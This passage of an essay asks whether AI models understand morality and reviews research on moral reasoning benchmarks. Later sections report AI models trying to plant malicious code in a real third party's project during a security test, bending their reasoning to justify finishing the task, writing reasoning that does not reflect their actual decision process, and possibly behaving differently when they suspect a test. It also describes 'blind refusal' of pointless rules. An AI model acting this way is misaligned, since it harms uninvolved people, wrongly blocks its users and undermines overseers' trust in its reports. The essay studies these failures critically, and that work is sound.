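A smaller set of 150 dilemmas comes closer to testing whether a model can follow someone else's explanation, because it requires the model to reason within a given moral theory. Models met about 65% of the criteria for Kant's ethics and for utilitarianism, but 57% for a theory that treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people. However, all of these theories appear in textbooks. A model might be able to follow Kant because it has read many summaries of his ethics, and still be unable to follow a new explanation from Ann's neighbour.

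### Judging similar cases alike

To judge similar cases, a model has to keep applying a reason when the wording changes and notice when the reason no longer applies. Kilov and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which language models did better than people on ethics datasets but reversed their verdicts after a rewording that didn't change the moral content. Snoswell and colleagues found that 28 of the 69 papers measured some form of consistency, and they call the results discouraging.

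Consistent verdicts don't show that a model understands its reasons, because a model that condemned every broken promise would also be consistent. A test therefore needs to include both changes to the case that should alter the verdict and changes that shouldn't.

Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to rely less on answer keys, which 52 of the papers used. They propose that a model should be reasonable in the way we expect of one another, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. The model should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar situations alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. People could then predict how it would respond to a reason and cooperate with it, even if they disagreed with some of its verdicts.

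That standard seems right for the journalist who can't decide whether to lie to her worried parents, but it requires less than Hills does. Someone might consistently hold, with decent arguments, that a promise binds you even after everyone has stopped relying on it. If promises matter because people plan around them, this person is reasonable about the cancelled flight but doesn't understand it.

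Researchers have also described a failure they call blind refusal, in which models uphold rules that are unjust or absurd. For example, Ann might belong to a car-sharing club that doesn't let members cancel a lift on the day, and have agreed to drive a friend to the airport. If the airline cancels the flight and the friend stays at home, an assistant with this failure would still refuse to help Ann get out of the drive. An assistant that understood the rule would see that it no longer protects anyone in this case.

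But a refusal doesn't always show a lack of understanding. The assistant can't check Ann's story, so a developer may want it to keep to the rules. A tester should ask the assistant whether the rule has any point here. If it explains that the rule is pointless and refuses anyway, it may be cautious, or its explanation may not affect what it does. If it can't see that the rule is pointless here, it has learned the rule without the reason.

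### Mature language and "moral ventriloquism"

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral arguments into six stages. At the first two, people appeal to punishment or self-interest. At the next two, they appeal to what others expect and to rules, and at the last two, they appeal to abstract principles such as rights. Someone who says Ann should go to the airport because otherwise her friend won't drive *her* next time is near the bottom of the scale.

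In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. They asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step first, or to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each response to a stage.

| Stage of the argument | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
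| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | 20% |

Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. The instructions made no significant difference, and the average for each dilemma stayed between 5.28 and 5.61. The researchers also found that some models used stage 5 or 6 arguments to support what the researchers considered stage 3 or 4 choices. They call the whole pattern moral ventriloquism, meaning that alignment training gives models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it.

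The stage scores don't support such a strong charge. An adult who had thought hard about ethics would also score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas, and we wouldn't call her a ventriloquist. A model doesn't grow up, so there is no reason to expect its answers to develop as a child's do, and neither Hills nor Sliwa makes understanding depend on how someone acquired it.

Kasat and colleagues call the models' answers to different dilemmas "logically indistinguishable", but they compared the answers' stages, not their arguments. A response about a stolen drug and one about a broken promise can both appeal to principle and have nothing else in common. The statistic they cite also fits the claim poorly because, as their appendix describes it, it measures whether models keep the same rank order across dilemmas. It could be high even if every model moved up a stage on one dilemma and down a stage on the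 next.

The claim that alignment training is responsible is weaker still. The researchers admit that it may be circular, since the highest stages closely resemble what developers reward. In response, they cite a model tuned for coding, Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say has had less moral training and scores lower. But by their own figures it scored higher on average (5.33) than Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general model of about the same size from the same family. The type of training had no significant effect overall, and they didn't include a group of models without alignment training.

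The split between reasons and choices is more interesting because it compares two parts of the same response. It was largest in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and smallest in the large reasoning models. For most models, the stage of the argument matched the stage of the choice fairly well. Assigning a stage to a choice is questionable, though, because people can make the same choice for reasons that belong to different stages. One person might refuse to steal a drug for fear of prison, and another because nobody could accept a world in which people take whatever they need.

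Kasat and colleagues did not check the stages against human judgement, and they present ventriloquism as a hypothesis. But they do show that mature moral language is nearly universal among these models, so it can't show which of them understand what they write. High scores, such as GPT-4's graduate-level result on a similar test in 2023, can't show this either. The researchers suggest a better experiment, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer is wrong.

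### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

According to Hills, understanding requires a person to draw the verdict from the reason. A model can write an excellent reason for a verdict that it reached in some other way, and a reader can't detect this from the text alone. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, none of which investigated whether the models based their verdicts on the justifications they gave.

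Outside ethics, there is direct evidence that models may not understand the reasons they state. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a model's chain of thought can explain an answer fluently while leaving out what produced it. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues reported that the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 also routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

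*MOREBENCH* offers a weaker check. After correcting for length, it found that models with better thinking traces tended to give better final answers. The correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.21 without the correction, but with only 14 models it could be chance. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the same models are good at both.

A better method is to change the fact that the reason cites and see whether the verdict changes. If a model says that Ann was wrong because her friend was counting on her for a lift, the tester can add that the friend had already found another one. If the model still condemns Ann for the same reason, her friend's reliance on her did not decide the verdict. This method also works on conduct, where more is at stake.

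### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. In a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They either let the model continue or stopped it and asked it about the maintainer.

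It took about four additions, on average, for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The order not to attack was therefore far more effective than the facts that made attacking wrong. When asked, the model could draw the right verdict from those facts, which is one of the abilities Hills describes, but the same facts made no visible difference while it was working. The model resembles Dishaw's hedge fund manager in this respect.

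A more charitable reading is that the model is like Xavier, who never thought of his family's worry. Asking a model whether an attack would hurt someone draws its attention to the harm, and nothing in the task does that. The transcripts give this reading some support. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may not have considered harm, although it could have done so without writing it down.

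When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. It inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, but human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. If the models had simply been confused, some of their bad arguments should have supported the view that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model fits its argument to the conclusion that lets it finish its task.

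Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and did was clear in just three, including Mythos 5. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, so it may have held back for that reason. These results all come from cybersecurity challenges, where the goal is to attack things, and a model might act on its judgement more consistently in other tasks, such as managing someone's diary.

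### Semler's argument, and the case for the models

Semler concluded in 2025 that AI systems lacked moral understanding on both Hills's and Sliwa's accounts, partly on the grounds that they had no mental states. None of the tests above can settle whether AI systems have mental states, but Semler's premises about what models can do are easier to check against newer systems.

Current models compare moral principles, find exceptions to them and criticise their own drafts, and the model that Kutasov and colleagues trained on advice gave a sensible argument against blackmailing people to survive. So the premise that models don't seem able to reflect critically on moral principles no longer holds as a claim about what they can write. These examples don't show that such reflection guides a model, and Mythos 5's arguments about the maintainer suggest that it may sometimes only support what the model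 was already doing.

Semler's warning that good scores may come from familiar test material still stands, and it fits the drop in performance that Kilov and colleagues found when they switched to new scenarios. But a current model might not do as badly on those scenarios. The warning is also a reason to distrust a high score rather than evidence that the model lacks understanding.

Later evidence gives more support to the suspicion that models respond to what people want rather than to moral reasons. The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues supports it for a model trained on scores alone. Mythos 5's behavior also fits it to some extent, since an instruction nearly always stopped the attack and the facts about a real person never did. But when asked, the model did treat those facts as showing that the attack would be harmful, without being told to say so.

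Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is much more favourable. According to the essay, the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human and seem to have the moral perception that once looked out of reach for machines. It invites readers to ask a very capable model, with reasoning switched on, about any moral problem they like. A facsimile would also produce an impressive conversation, but readers can make the test harder by inventing their own cases and changing the details. If the model keeps finding the right reason, and drops it when it no longer applies, it has most of what Hills asks for. May, by contrast, doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

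A defender of the models can also point out that people fail many of these tests. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, many participants argued for the opposite of their own opinions. People also do things they know they shouldn't, and we don't usually conclude that they never knew. If making a bad argument for a convenient conclusion ruled out moral understanding, hardly anyone would have it.

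This defence works better on Sliwa's account than it first appears. Mythos 5 might have had the capacity for moral understanding and failed to use it on the maintainer, much as a tired driver with good eyesight can miss a sign. But if the driver missed the sign every time, with 16 people pointing at it, we would wonder about his eyesight. Semler would presumably reply that the comparison assumes somebody who could have seen the sign and known what it meant. Because the newer models can do so much of what the older ones couldn't, the argument now depends mostly on that claim about mental states.
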